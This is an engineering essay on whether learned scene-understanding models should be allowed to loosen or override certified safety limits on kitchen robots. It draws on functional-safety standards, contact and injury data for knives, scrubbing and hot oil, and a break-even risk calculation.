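# Should learned scene understanding be allowed to relax or override safety-rated robot limits?

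## Safety-rated limits and the ways a learned model could change them

Robots that share a room with people run under limits: a top speed, a maximum contact force, a minimum distance from the nearest person, and a boundary that the arm may not cross. When a robot arm in a kitchen holds a knife, for example, its control system keeps the arm slow on the assumption that a cook's hand could come under the blade at any moment. A camera above the counter feeds a learned model, meaning any trained component that judges the scene, from a simple person detector to a vision-language model that answers questions about images. If the model detects nobody nearby, the speed limit slows the work without protecting anyone, unless the model has missed a person, in which case the limit may be all that keeps the blade from a hand. The question is whether the model's output should be allowed to loosen the limit.

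Engineers disagree, in good part because the evidence for a certified limit differs from the evidence for a model's report.

### What makes a limit safety-rated

A robot limit is safety-rated when the control system that enforces it has an assessed rate of dangerous failure, meaning failure that leaves the hazard unguarded. A speed cap written into the robot's task program is not safety-rated without that assessment. The assessment covers the whole safety function, from sensor through logic to actuator. For example, a laser scanner detects a leg, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and a pair of heavy switches called contactors cuts power to the motors.

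The required reliability of the chain depends on the harm it prevents. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets out the three questions that designers answer under ISO 13849-1, the main standard for machine safety controls: could the injury be irreversible, is a person in the danger zone often or for long, and could that person still get out of the way? For a knife beside a working cook, the answer to at least the first two is yes. The answers determine a required performance level (PL), from a to e, and each level corresponds to a band of PFHd, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The bands below come from IDEC's *Group safety standards / ISO13849-1*, a component maker's guide, and the last column converts them into running time.

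| Performance level | PFHd | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

PL d is a common target for robots near people. (Newer documents write PFH, for the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, as in DGUV's *Änderung der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).)

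Dangerous failures are too rare to measure such a figure directly, so engineers calculate it from four inputs: the structure of the circuit (one channel, or two that check each other), the mean time to dangerous failure of the parts, the share of dangerous failures that automatic self-tests catch, and the precautions against a single cause, such as overheating, disabling both channels at once. They then add the results for each link in the chain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Siemens calculation for an emergency stop. Detection contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, evaluation 5.0 and the contactors 1.5, for a total of roughly 7.4, which is low enough for PL e. If any link lacks a figure, the total for the chain can't be calculated.

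A certified chain also has a defined response to failure. If the two channels disagree or messages stop arriving, the machine falls back to a safe state, which for an ordinary arm means standing still with the power off. A humanoid can't safely do the same, because a walking robot falls over without power. Ding and colleagues cut the communication link to a Unitree G1 humanoid in four ways, three times each, and every time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They still claim no performance level for the complete system, because nobody has established a failure rate for the software that keeps the robot upright.

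Learned models usually come with a different kind of figure, such as a person detector's average accuracy on a test set. A detector that is right on 99.9% of images, at ten images a second, gives 36 wrong answers an hour, while PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Many of those errors are false alarms, or misses that the next image corrects, so this comparison overstates the risk. But errors also cluster. A cook crouching in front of the oven may go undetected for a full minute, and the average accuracy would not show it. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that dangerous misses happen less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without one. That is about 340 years for one robot or four months for a thousand, and the result would hold only for kitchens like those in the test.

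A further mismatch is that the model can miss a person when no hardware has failed, and I think this matters more than the arithmetic. IFA separates random hardware failures, which PFHd measures, from systematic faults, such as software errors, which are in the design from the start and which engineers reduce through disciplined development and testing. A miss on working hardware belongs with the systematic faults, so a good PFHd for the camera and computer would not cover it. It also doesn't trigger the fallback, because the model outputs "clear" whether the area is empty or it has overlooked someone.

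### Keeping a distance and softening contact

Speed and separation monitoring is one of two methods that cover most work near people. The robot slows or stops early enough to be at rest before a person can reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical factory version, in which a laser scanner watches an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm runs at full speed while the warning field is clear. As a person walks in, the permitted speed falls linearly, reaching zero at the edge of the protective field. This linear rule is practical because a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance testing. A formula based on approach speed and stopping time sets the required size of the fields.

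Certified robots already speed up in an empty room. A safety-rated limit may depend on the scene if a safety-rated sensor measures the scene. The dispute is over whether a learned model may take that measurement instead, or may make judgments that a scanner cannot, such as whether an object at the counter is a person or a trolley.

Power and force limiting instead assumes that the robot and person will touch, and keeps forces and pressures below thresholds for pain or injury. These thresholds vary by body region, and they differ between a hand trapped against the counter and an arm that the robot merely pushes aside. Sharp edges make the method hard to apply, because even a light push with a blade produces high pressure. The method is much better suited to a robot holding a sponge.

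*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of contact limits, explains that without human tracking, the designer must set speed and energy limits for the most sensitive body region, typically the face. This guarantees compliance but significantly reduces performance. A perception system that could tell a forearm from a face would permit higher limits, but only if it could do so reliably.

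### Which rules apply

The rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, which was updated in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the finished application. Part 1 divides robots into two classes and adds a force test for Class I (ISO, 2025). According to Matthias Umbreit, who works on the ISO robotics committee, Class I robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only PL b (*The new standards for industrial robots*, IBF Solutions). All other robots are Class II.

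The 2011 edition required PL d for almost every safety function. The new one gives each function its own default: PL c for the emergency stop, and PL d for the protective stop and for the reduced-speed limit of at most 250 mm/s. A designer may depart from a default only if a more comprehensive risk assessment supports it. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, up from just a few. Nelson Shea, who chaired the working group, expects the old edition to lapse around spring 2027. In the European Union, the new texts became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them has a presumption of conformity with the safety requirements they cover.

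The new edition also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work alongside people, including both methods above. It drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats only applications as collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife.

The scope of Part 2 excludes household products and service robots that the public can access, as well as hazards from processing materials such as food (ISO, 2025). A restaurant kitchen closed to the public could qualify as an industrial environment, but a home kitchen could not. Even in the restaurant, the standard would not cover the hazards of cutting food.

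The main standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, on personal care robots. ISO (2014) names three types: mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. The committee confirmed that edition in 2020. Its successor, which extends to service robots in personal and commercial use, is a final draft in ISO's approval phase. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment contains a clause on autonomous decisions and actions. Two more documents are at an earlier stage: a separate standard for household robots, listed in January 2026 as BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), and an ISO working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots.

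### Five grades of authority

"Letting the model decide" could mean letting it relax a limit, override it, or do something milder. Relaxing a limit means replacing it with a looser one for as long as some condition appears to hold. Overriding it means acting against the limit while it is still in force, or switching off the function that enforces it.

| Grade | What the model's output can do | Example in the kitchen |
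|---|---|---|
| Advise | Inform a person or a planner; all limits stay put | A screen shows "counter clear" and the cook decides whether to start the cutting program |
| Tighten | Add a restriction, never remove one | The model detects a child at the door and the arm stops, although the scanner field is clear |
| Choose | Select among settings that an assessor approved beforehand | The model recognises the tool and selects the "sponge" or the "knife" setting |
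| Relax | Loosen a limit up to an outer bound | With nobody in view the arm speeds up, and the certified controller blocks anything above a fixed maximum |
| Override | Defeat a limit that is in force | The model classifies the object in the scanner field as a trolley and switches the scanner off |

The outer bound in the fourth row is the loosest limit that the certified system allows, whatever the model reports.

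Ding and colleagues' humanoid has an onboard laser sensor that can only tighten the robot's safety limits. The sensor can stop the robot before it reaches an obstacle, but the engineers don't count this stop in their safety argument, which relies on a certified light curtain. This arrangement doesn't require a learned model, but one would fit into it easily, because the certified protection would be unchanged if the extra stop failed.

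The distinction between choosing a limit and relaxing one is less clear than it looks in the table. In the factory system of *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a learned monitor predicts from 3D scans where a collision could occur, and its prediction switches the robot between normal speed, reduced speed and a protective stop. The monitor only chooses among preset settings, but if it misses a person, the robot continues at normal speed, so the limit is relaxed while the hazard is present. The designers kept other protections as backups, including the robot's built-in collision stop and a workspace layout that keeps heads and faces mostly out of reach. Whether such a system is acceptable depends on how well those protections work when the monitor is wrong.

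The same test applies to an outer bound. The model hardly needs a safety rating if the fastest permitted motion would be tolerable even with a person in the way, because a mistake would do little harm. But if that motion is tolerable only in an empty room, people's safety depends on the model correctly reporting that the room is empty.

### The case for loosening and the case against

Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that fixed worst-case limits are left over from a time when robots were caged arms repeating one program. In Sharif's view, robots that learn new tasks and move around need a virtual, programmable cage, with boundaries that grow and shrink as people and the robot move. Sharif co-founded a company that stands to gain from such a change, but engineers without that interest report the same difficulty. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*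 describes distance-based monitoring as often overly conservative and hard to deploy in cramped shared workspaces, where people and equipment block the sensor's view.

A limit can also make the robot so slow that an operator tapes over a sensor or bridges a switch, leaving no protection at all. IFA counts defeating safeguards as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which a designer must consider from the start. One of its tests of adequate risk reduction is that protective measures should not impair the usability of the machine. On this view, a model that loosens the limit at sensible moments could leave people safer than a strict limit that somebody disables.

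The opposing position is that an unverified judgment must never remove a verified protection. The strongest argument for it is the addition rule. Once a model's output can relax a limit, the model is part of the safety function, and its dangerous failures count towards the total. If nobody can put a defensible number on those failures, the function no longer has a performance level, however good the scanner and the contactors are. Ding and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own robot. They write that a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely may reduce the risk, but does not by itself supply the failure rate required for certification.

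Some developers declare that safety does not depend on the model or its camera. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for humanoids controlled by a language model, states that its depth camera is not safety-rated and that no safety rule therefore relies on the camera's accuracy. But one of the rules cuts speed to 30% when a person is within a metre, and the same camera measures that distance. The rule probably can't work if the measurement is badly wrong. The declaration makes sense as a way to avoid claiming certified protection, but the rule still seems to need an accurate camera.

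Sharif's proposal is more cautious than its rhetoric. Sharif accepts that neural networks are not inherently deterministic and wants a predictable "safety kernel" underneath that holds even when AI perception fails. A learned model therefore could not override the safety limits, but Sharif leaves open what information the kernel would use to decide that a boundary may shrink. If it measures the distance to people with rated sensors, defenders of fixed certification have little to object to, since speed and separation monitoring already works that way. Sharif also suggests replacing expensive rated sensors with an array of cheap and diverse ones, which would need evidence that the sensors do not all fail together. For example, if two cameras run the same model and one misses a cook, the other is likely to miss the cook too.

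## What cutting, scrubbing and cooking need that generic limits forbid

Safety limits restrict kitchen tasks in different ways, and loosening them solves only some of the problems. Scrubbing a burnt pan can take more force and speed than a robot is allowed to use near someone's face. A knife pressed hard enough to cut food can also cut a person, however slowly the arm moves. Hot oil can burn someone long after the robot has stopped.

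### Cutting food

Cutting takes less force than one might expect. *Peduncle Gripping and Cutting Force for Strawberry Harvesting Robotic End-effector Design* (2022) reports peaks of 5.8 N and 7.2 N for the stems of two strawberry varieties at the best blade angle. (One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams.) Vegetables need more. In *Periodic robust robotic rock chop via virtual model control* (2025), Zhang, Iida and Forni had a robot arm rock a curved knife through spring onion, cucumber, courgette, carrot and potato. All 100 cuts were complete, with a contact force of around 20 N, and the arm could make nearly one cut a second.

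Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting*, let a learned controller choose the downward force and the sawing speed. They capped the force at 30 N and the speed at 2 cm/s, partly for safety and partly to keep the knife mount stable. The controller kept settling on the full 30 N. Luo and Yuan took this to suggest that the cap is too low, but noted that their scoring may have rewarded fast progress too heavily. With fixed settings at 30 N and the right knife and motion, the robot still cut every food, so the cap seems to slow cutting more than it limits what the robot can cut. Three people cutting in their own style were about 20% to 70% faster than the learned controller on cucumber, tofu, butter, cheese and sausage, and more than twice as fast on sweet potato.

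None of this exceeds the generic limits on force or speed. ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 N on a trapped hand and 65 N on a face, both well above 30 N. The sawing speed is less than a tenth of the 250 mm/s allowed in reduced-speed operation. Even the rock chop averages only about 100 mm/s if the knife rises and falls 5 cm at each cut.

A knife breaches the limit on pressure, which is force divided by contact area. Suppose the blade presses on a finger with 10 N, along 20 mm of an edge that is 0.01 mm wide. The contact area is 0.2 mm², or 0.002 cm², so the pressure is 10 ÷ 0.002 = 5,000 N/cm². ISO/TS 15066 sets the limits for hands and fingers in the low hundreds of N/cm². The table applies the same calculation to the measured forces and compares each result with a round limit of 200 N/cm².

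| Force on the blade | Pressure on the finger | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 N, the most the limit allows | 200 N/cm² | 1 |
| 5.8 to 7.2 N, strawberry stems | 2,900 to 3,600 N/cm² | 15 to 18 |
| 10 N, the worked example | 5,000 N/cm² | 25 |
| 20 N, rock-chopping vegetables | 10,000 N/cm² | 50 |
| 30 N, Luo and Yuan's cap | 15,000 N/cm² | 75 |

The edge width is an assumption, and skin yields under a blade, so the true figures will differ, but not by enough to close the gap. For 20 N to produce only 200 N/cm², the edge would have to touch a metre of skin or be half a millimetre wide, and an edge that wide would crush a tomato instead of cutting it. No force useful for cutting would keep a sharp blade within a pressure limit.

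A lower force cap would not make the knife safe either, because a blade that slides sideways cuts with less force. *DiSECt* (2022), a simulator for robotic cutting, explains this through energy. Opening a cut takes a certain amount of work, and work is force multiplied by distance. If pressing straight down through 3 cm of food takes 20 N, the work is 0.6 joules. A slanting stroke that covers 6 cm on the way through needs an average of only 10 N, ignoring friction. The same applies to a finger, so gentle sawing may cut skin at a force that looks harmless. The pressure limits come from tests of when blunt contact begins to hurt, and separate injury experiments are needed to establish how deep a blade goes.

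The hazard therefore lies in the tool, and relaxing the robot's force limit doesn't change it. Distance from the blade protects people. Both cutting experiments held the food in clamps, so nobody's fingers were near the knife. A human cook holds the food by hand, and Luo and Yuan observed that holding it closer to the cut tends to improve the slice. If a robot cut a carrot while a person held it, the person's hand would be where the pressure is intolerable.

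Speed and separation monitoring can keep people away from the blade where rated sensors cover the area. If the robot relied on a learned model to permit cutting instead, a person the model missed would have no second protection. Stopping in time would help less than with an ordinary arm, since a motionless knife can still cut someone who walks into it. Enclosed cutters avoid much of this risk by keeping fingers away from the blade.

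### Scrubbing a pan

Scrubbing with a sponge can exceed generic limits on force and speed even when the pressure is very low. Suppose a burnt patch takes a push of 80 N (an illustrative figure, not a measurement), enough to make a kitchen scale read about 8 kg. Over a 60 cm² sponge, that is about 1.3 N/cm², less than a hundredth of the pressure limit for a hand, but the force still exceeds the 65 N allowed on a face. Two back-and-forth strokes a second, each 10 cm long in either direction, average 400 mm/s, well over the reduced-speed limit of 250 mm/s.

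Without human tracking, the face limit applies to the whole task. A robot that detects collisions from joint loads also can't easily tell a pan from a person, because pressing on either with 80 N produces much the same reading. If the collision stop is set at 65 N, the robot halts in the middle of scrubbing.

Relaxing a limit can resolve this conflict. If a camera model detected that the sponge was in the pan and no head was near the sink, the certified controller could permit 80 N. The outer bound could stay below the 140 N limit for a hand. If the model failed to detect a hand between the sponge and the pan, the contact would still be within the force and pressure limits. If it failed to detect a child's face, the force would exceed the limit by about a quarter. That is a much smaller error than with the knife, although a face pressed against a hard sink could still be hurt.

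However, the force limit should not be loosened on its own. If the sponge slips off the rim while the arm is pushing with 80 N, nothing resists the push. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg would then accelerate at 16 m/s² and reach 0.8 m/s, twice the scrubbing speed, in the 50 milliseconds that a controller might take to react. A safety case for the higher force would have to include this slip, and the speed limit would have to restrict the resulting motion.

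A pan in an unexpected position causes similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues built a controller that behaves like springs attached to the knife and compared it with controllers that replayed a recorded path. When they raised the cutting board, a stiff path-following controller failed at 24 mm because of excessive contact force, and a softer one failed at 32 mm. The spring-like controller kept cutting at 40 mm. In scrubbing, a spring-like controller would let the robot press hard without ramming a pan that sits higher than expected. Some learned models set the force or stiffness themselves.

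The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits that suit this kind of work better than a single maximum. Its "force envelope" limits the size of the force, how fast it rises and the total push delivered in an impact, with different values for different surfaces and stages of the task. A scrubbing robot could then press hard only after a gentle first contact with the pan. The envelope would also have to change with the tool. A metal scraper that touches along 50 mm of an edge half a millimetre wide turns the same 80 N into 320 N/cm², which, as with the knife, is above the limit for a hand.

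### Cooking on a hot hob

A robot can carry a frying pan within every limit on force and speed and still cause a serious burn, because its force and speed monitoring doesn't measure temperature. Frying oil is typically at 160 to 190 °C. According to ISO 13732-1, the standard for burns from touchable surfaces, bare metal can burn skin in a one-second touch once it reaches roughly 65 to 70 °C.

Hot oil also remains a hazard after the robot stops moving. A litre of oil at 180 °C in an open pan probably takes around half an hour to cool to 60 °C in a 20 °C room, by a rough calculation from its heat capacity and surface area. The humanoid in Ding and colleagues' tests came to a standstill in about a second. A robot that stopped that quickly would be in its safe state for the rest of the half hour, while the oil could still burn someone.

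Stopping can make matters worse. If the arm freezes while the hob stays on, the oil keeps heating and may catch fire. Braking can also spill it. Under steady braking, a liquid's surface tilts to a slope equal to the deceleration divided by gravity. In a pan 24 cm across, oil that sits 3 cm below the rim reaches it at about 2.5 m/s². At that deceleration, an arm needs just over 1 cm to stop from 250 mm/s, but 20 cm from 1 m/s. With a higher speed limit, the arm would therefore have to either brake hard enough to spill the oil or risk reaching a person before it stops.

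According to World Health Organization data cited by Children's Health, a Texas hospital group, about a third of children's burns are related to cooking, and hot liquids are an especially common cause. The group advises teaching younger children to stay three feet (about 90 cm) from the stove. Speed and separation monitoring instead measures distance from the robot, so it may indicate a safe distance once the arm has moved away, even as a child reaches for the pan handle.

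Relaxing a robot limit can't solve this, except possibly when a person walks in while oil is overheating. A protective stop would leave the pan on the heat, and letting the robot move it might prevent a fire. But the robot would then be carrying hot oil near the person, based on a learned model's estimate that this was less dangerous. If the safety system turned off the hob whenever the robot stopped, there would be much less need to rely on that estimate, although the oil would still have to cool.

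### What home-robot makers allow

Makers have mostly dealt with these hazards by excluding objects and people. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, said in late 2025 that the company's home humanoid NEO can't pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. That rules out knives and hot pans but not sponges, and NEO's hands are suited to wet work because they are rated as submersible, according to 1X's *NEO* product page. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that the hands have touch sensing and force control, but that the robot's autonomy is not yet reliable enough for everyday chores.

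1X may have since relaxed its rule on hot things. Dolejš (2026), in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report from November, puts ironing first in the headline about NEO but notes that the robot manages only basic chores alone. Either 1X now permits some hot tools, or an employee does the ironing by guiding NEO remotely, as 1X offers for chores the robot hasn't learned. The product page gives no rule on hot or sharp objects that would settle which is true.

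The page does list a payload of 18 pounds (about 8 kg) per arm, more than a full frying pan weighs. It also lists a head injury criterion below 250. This measure comes from car crash testing and is calculated from how sharply a blow accelerates the head. It is useful evidence about a soft robot bumping into someone, but not about a blade or a pan of oil in the robot's hand. The listed top speed of the hands is 8 m/s, 32 times the industrial reduced-speed limit.

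Other makers leave more of the protection to the user. temi's *Safety Warning*, for a wheeled home robot with a tray, tells owners not to load it with hot drinks, open containers of liquid, or flammable or fragile objects. EngineAI's *Product Safe Use Statement and Disclaimer* requires that no people, pets or valuables be within 5 metres of its humanoid in normal operation, so in most kitchens nobody could stay in the room with it.

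Banning robots from handling certain objects is crude, but it suits robots that still make frequent mistakes. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. If the robot is holding a sponge, most of those mistakes would do little harm, such as leaving a puddle.

A ban still requires a person or sensor to recognise the banned object. A knife is often visible, but it may be under a tea towel. A hot pan can look exactly like a cold one, so a rule against hot objects can't be enforced with an ordinary camera alone. It also requires information such as a temperature reading or a record of when the hob was last on.

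## What a wrong relaxation costs

A wrong relaxation loosens a limit while the hazard is present. The result may be a near miss, a bruise or a cut tendon, depending on how fast the arm is moving, what it is holding, and whether the person can get out of the way.

### Speed and trapping

The energy of an impact is half the arm's effective mass times its speed squared. Effective mass is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact, and it changes with the arm's posture. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg carries 0.125 J at the reduced-speed limit of 0.25 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, six times as fast, it carries 4.5 J, which is 36 times as much energy.

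In a free impact, the hand recoils and absorbs only part of that energy. In clamping, the arm traps the hand against something solid, such as a counter, and the hand absorbs all the energy. The motors may also keep pushing afterwards.

A spring model gives a rough idea of the difference. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) uses a spring of 75 N/mm to represent a hand or a face in force tests. If the spring absorbs all the energy, the peak force is the speed times the square root of mass times stiffness. A robot with a moving mass of 4 kg that traps a hand at 0.25 m/s therefore exerts a peak force of 0.25 × √(4 × 75,000), or about 137 N. In a free impact, the mass in the formula is the product of the robot's mass and the body part's mass, divided by their sum, so a light hand (0.6 kg in the standard) takes far less force than a head (4.4 kg).

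| Contact with a hard 4 kg arm | Peak at 0.25 m/s | Peak at 1.5 m/s | Limit for a brief peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 49 N | 297 N | 280 N |
| Hand, trapped against a counter | 137 N | 822 N | 280 N (140 N if sustained) |
| Face, free to recoil | 99 N | 595 N | 65 N |

At 1.5 m/s the free hand is only slightly over its limit, while the trapped hand is at nearly three times its limit. The face is over its limit even at reduced speed, although padding on the robot arm would lower the figure. DGUV wants the workspace laid out to rule out contact with the head, and accepts clamping only of arms and hands, and only where designers can't prevent it entirely.

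### Where the contact limits come from

DGUV lists the following limits for sustained contact, which ISO/TS 15066 adopted. A range means that the pressure limit varies between points in the region.

| Body region | Pressure (N/cm²) | Force (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 |
| Face | 110 | 65 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 |
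| Abdomen | 140 | 110 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 |

For a brief free impact, both limits double, except on the skull and face.

DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes the experiment behind the pressure column, in which researchers pressed on 100 volunteers, who pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The standard uses the third quartile of the results as the limit, so about three-quarters of the volunteers were already in pain at that pressure. The force column comes from a review of 180 publications, and its limits are meant to stay below even minor injury. The doubling for free impacts also comes from the literature, and DGUV considers it conservative.

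Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, objects that the existing limits rest on a literature survey and that nobody has verified them on people. This objection applies more to the force limits and the doubling than to the pressure limits. The institute has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure probe, and calculated new limits for all 29 body points in the specification.

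Going slightly over a limit is therefore more likely to cause pain than injury. But the table has no values for children, and DGUV excludes household robots from its guidance, so these numbers are at best a starting point for a child in a home kitchen.

### Knives, screwdrivers and edges

The best-known tests of robots with sharp tools took place at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, fixed a scalpel, a kitchen knife, scissors, a steak knife and a screwdriver rigidly to a lightweight arm. In the first test, the arm drove the kitchen knife towards a point 8 cm inside a silicone block at 0.25 m/s. When the arm did not react to the collision, the blade went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N, so reduced speed alone would not prevent a deep stab wound.

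Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* reports that the researchers then tested on a dead pig's leg and finally on the arm of a volunteer, Haddadin. *Are You Still Doubting Collaborative Robot Safety?* (Bélanger-Barrette, 2015) describes DLR's video of the tests on meat. At 0.64 m/s without collision detection, the tools sank in deeply. With detection on, the arm stopped when it detected contact, and the same tools at the same speed made shallow wounds or none. Slicing with a kitchen knife and a scalpel gave a similar result.

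Collision detection works better when a blade enters soft tissue than when the robot strikes a hard, blunt blow. When a rigid arm hits a skull, the force peaks before any controller can react. Soft tissue gives way more slowly, so the arm has time to stop before the blade goes deep.

The video does not prove that force-limited robots can do dangerous tasks safely, although Bélanger-Barrette, who writes for the gripper maker Robotiq, takes it as proof. The tests did not cover the head or vital organs, and allowing the robot to cut weakens the protection that worked in them. Cutting vegetables takes around 20 N, so the detection threshold has to be higher than that while the robot works. If the force in the silicone rose evenly to 220 N over 35 mm, a threshold of 10 N would trip after 1.6 mm and one of 30 N after nearly 5 mm, before adding the distance the arm needs to stop. Skin differs from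 silicone, but a higher threshold would allow a deeper cut in skin too.

More recent experiments measured how much energy it takes to break the skin. For *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), Kirschner, Huber and colleagues used pigs' feet as a substitute for human hands and struck them with a weighted pendulum in 1,080 glancing collisions. The pendulum carried a right-angled wedge, a right-angled edge or a 1.6 mm-thick metal sheet. About 11% of the collisions at 45° and 19% of those at 70° caused an abrasion, a cut or a tendon injury.

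| Shape | Energy threshold for open skin injury | Speed of a 4 kg arm with that energy |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.78 J | 0.62 m/s |
| Sheet | 1.10 J | 0.74 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.68 J | 1.16 m/s |

At 1.5 m/s, the 4 kg arm has nearly six times the threshold energy for the edge. An injury still isn't certain, since half of the harmless collisions at 70° had more than 4.7 J. But the thresholds for head-on blows are less than half as high, judging by the group's earlier pendulum tests in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024).

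The true threshold for the edge may be lower than 0.78 J, because a few cuts occurred even at the gentlest settings, and the lightest pendulum at the lowest speed still carried about 0.7 J. Kirschner and colleagues call for tests at lower energies. The thresholds also do not apply to a kitchen knife, which concentrates the same energy on a much smaller area.

Such data could still support limits for particular tools. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), the group treated a Phillips screwdriver as an edge, calculated the arm's effective mass in a chosen posture, and looked up the highest speed that should leave no more than an imprint on the skin. They checked the procedure by having the robot run the screwdriver into a pig specimen at that speed.

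### Burns

Burns depend on temperature and contact time. According to ISO 13732-1, bare metal burns skin in one second at 65 to 70 °C, one minute at 51 °C, ten minutes at 48 °C and eight hours at 43 °C. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that hot water can cause third-degree burns in two seconds at 66 °C, six seconds at 60 °C, thirty seconds at 54 °C and five minutes at 49 °C.

Trapping makes a moderately hot object much more dangerous. Someone who brushes against a 55 °C pot pulls away unharmed. If the arm pins their hand against the pot and then stops with its brakes on, the hand may burn within a minute, even though the force is within its limit. DGUV requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. Frying oil leaves no time to pull away before it burns, and a splash stays on the skin.

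### The break-even rule

Let B be the benefit of a correct relaxation, C the net loss from a wrong one, and p the probability that a given relaxation is wrong. The average result of relaxing is (1 − p)B − pC. It is positive only if

p < B / (B + C).

Suppose a correct relaxation saves ten seconds of a cook's time, worth 5 cents at $18 an hour, and one in ten wrong relaxations leads to an injury costing $500,000, so the average loss per wrong relaxation is $50,000. The break-even probability that a relaxation is wrong is then 0.05 ÷ 50,000.05, or about one in a million.

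This probability is the chance that a person is there when the model reports that the area is clear. It differs from the model's miss rate because it also depends on how often people are around. For example, suppose someone is near the arm in 1,000 of 10,000 judgments and the model misses one person in 1,000. It then reports "clear" correctly about 9,000 times and wrongly once. About one relaxation in 9,000 is therefore wrong, which is roughly 110 times the break-even rate. To break even in this kitchen, the model could miss only about one person in 110,000.

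Doubt about the model makes the rule stricter. Suppose tests suggest that two relaxations in ten million are wrong, which is well below the break-even rate. If there is also a 5% chance that the kitchen differs so much from the test kitchens that the true rate is one in 10,000, the average is about five in a million. At that rate, relaxing the limit loses money on average, almost entirely because of the unlikely case.

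Comparing savings and injuries only in money also ignores who gains and who gets hurt. The restaurant's owner collects the 5 cents, while a cook or dishwasher risks a serious hand injury. If C is based on lost wages, the rule permits more danger near a low-paid worker than near a well-paid one. The rule also lets a million small savings offset one serious injury, an exchange the injured person may never have agreed to. A regulator could reasonably reject a relaxation that passes the rule, but it is hard to see a case for allowing one that fails even when C includes only the financial loss.

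### From one relaxation to an hour of work

Certified limits have a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour, so the allowed risk per relaxation depends on how often they are relaxed. If the maximum is one dangerous failure per million hours and there are 30 relaxations an hour, each can have at most a 1 in 30 million chance of causing a dangerous failure. This is 30 times stricter than break-even in the example.

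Under the money rule, 30 wrong relaxations per million hours would instead be acceptable, or one every just under four years of continuous running. That rate falls in the PL a band, far short of PL d.

Even 3 in 100 million is a higher error rate than the model can be allowed, because the scanner, controller and contactors need part of the same failure budget. PFHd also counts failures that leave a hazard unguarded while nobody is nearby, whereas a wrong relaxation requires the hazard to be present. The allowance for each relaxation also shrinks as relaxations become more frequent, so a robot that relaxes its limit 300 times an hour has a tenth as much for each.

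### What an outer bound changes

An outer bound leaves p alone and reduces C. With the benefit still at 5 cents, the break-even probability changes almost in proportion.

| Average loss from a wrong relaxation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $5 | about 1 in 100 |
| $500 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| $50,000 | about 1 in a million |
| $5 million | about 1 in 100 million |

A modest bound on speed can also keep much of the benefit. Ignoring acceleration, an arm takes 4 seconds to travel a metre at 0.25 m/s, 2 seconds at 0.5 m/s and 0.67 seconds at 1.5 m/s. Raising the speed from 0.25 to only 0.5 m/s therefore gives 60% of the time saving of going to 1.5 m/s, with under 9% of the added energy. By the spring model, the peak force on a trapped hand at 0.5 m/s would be 274 N, just within the 280 N allowed. If the hand stayed trapped, the force limit would still have to reduce this to 140 N. A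 blow to the face would reach about 200 N, three times the limit for the face, so the bound would be suitable only where heads can't get into the arm's path.

When engineers measure contact forces, DGUV requires them to switch off any limit that isn't a safety function, or to assume the worst case. So an assessor would test the robot at its outer bound, as if the model had wrongly relaxed the limit every time.

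A speed bound reduces C much less for a knife, because the DLR blade penetrated 35 mm at 0.25 m/s. A certified boundary that keeps the blade over the chopping board would reduce C more, provided that hands stay off the board.

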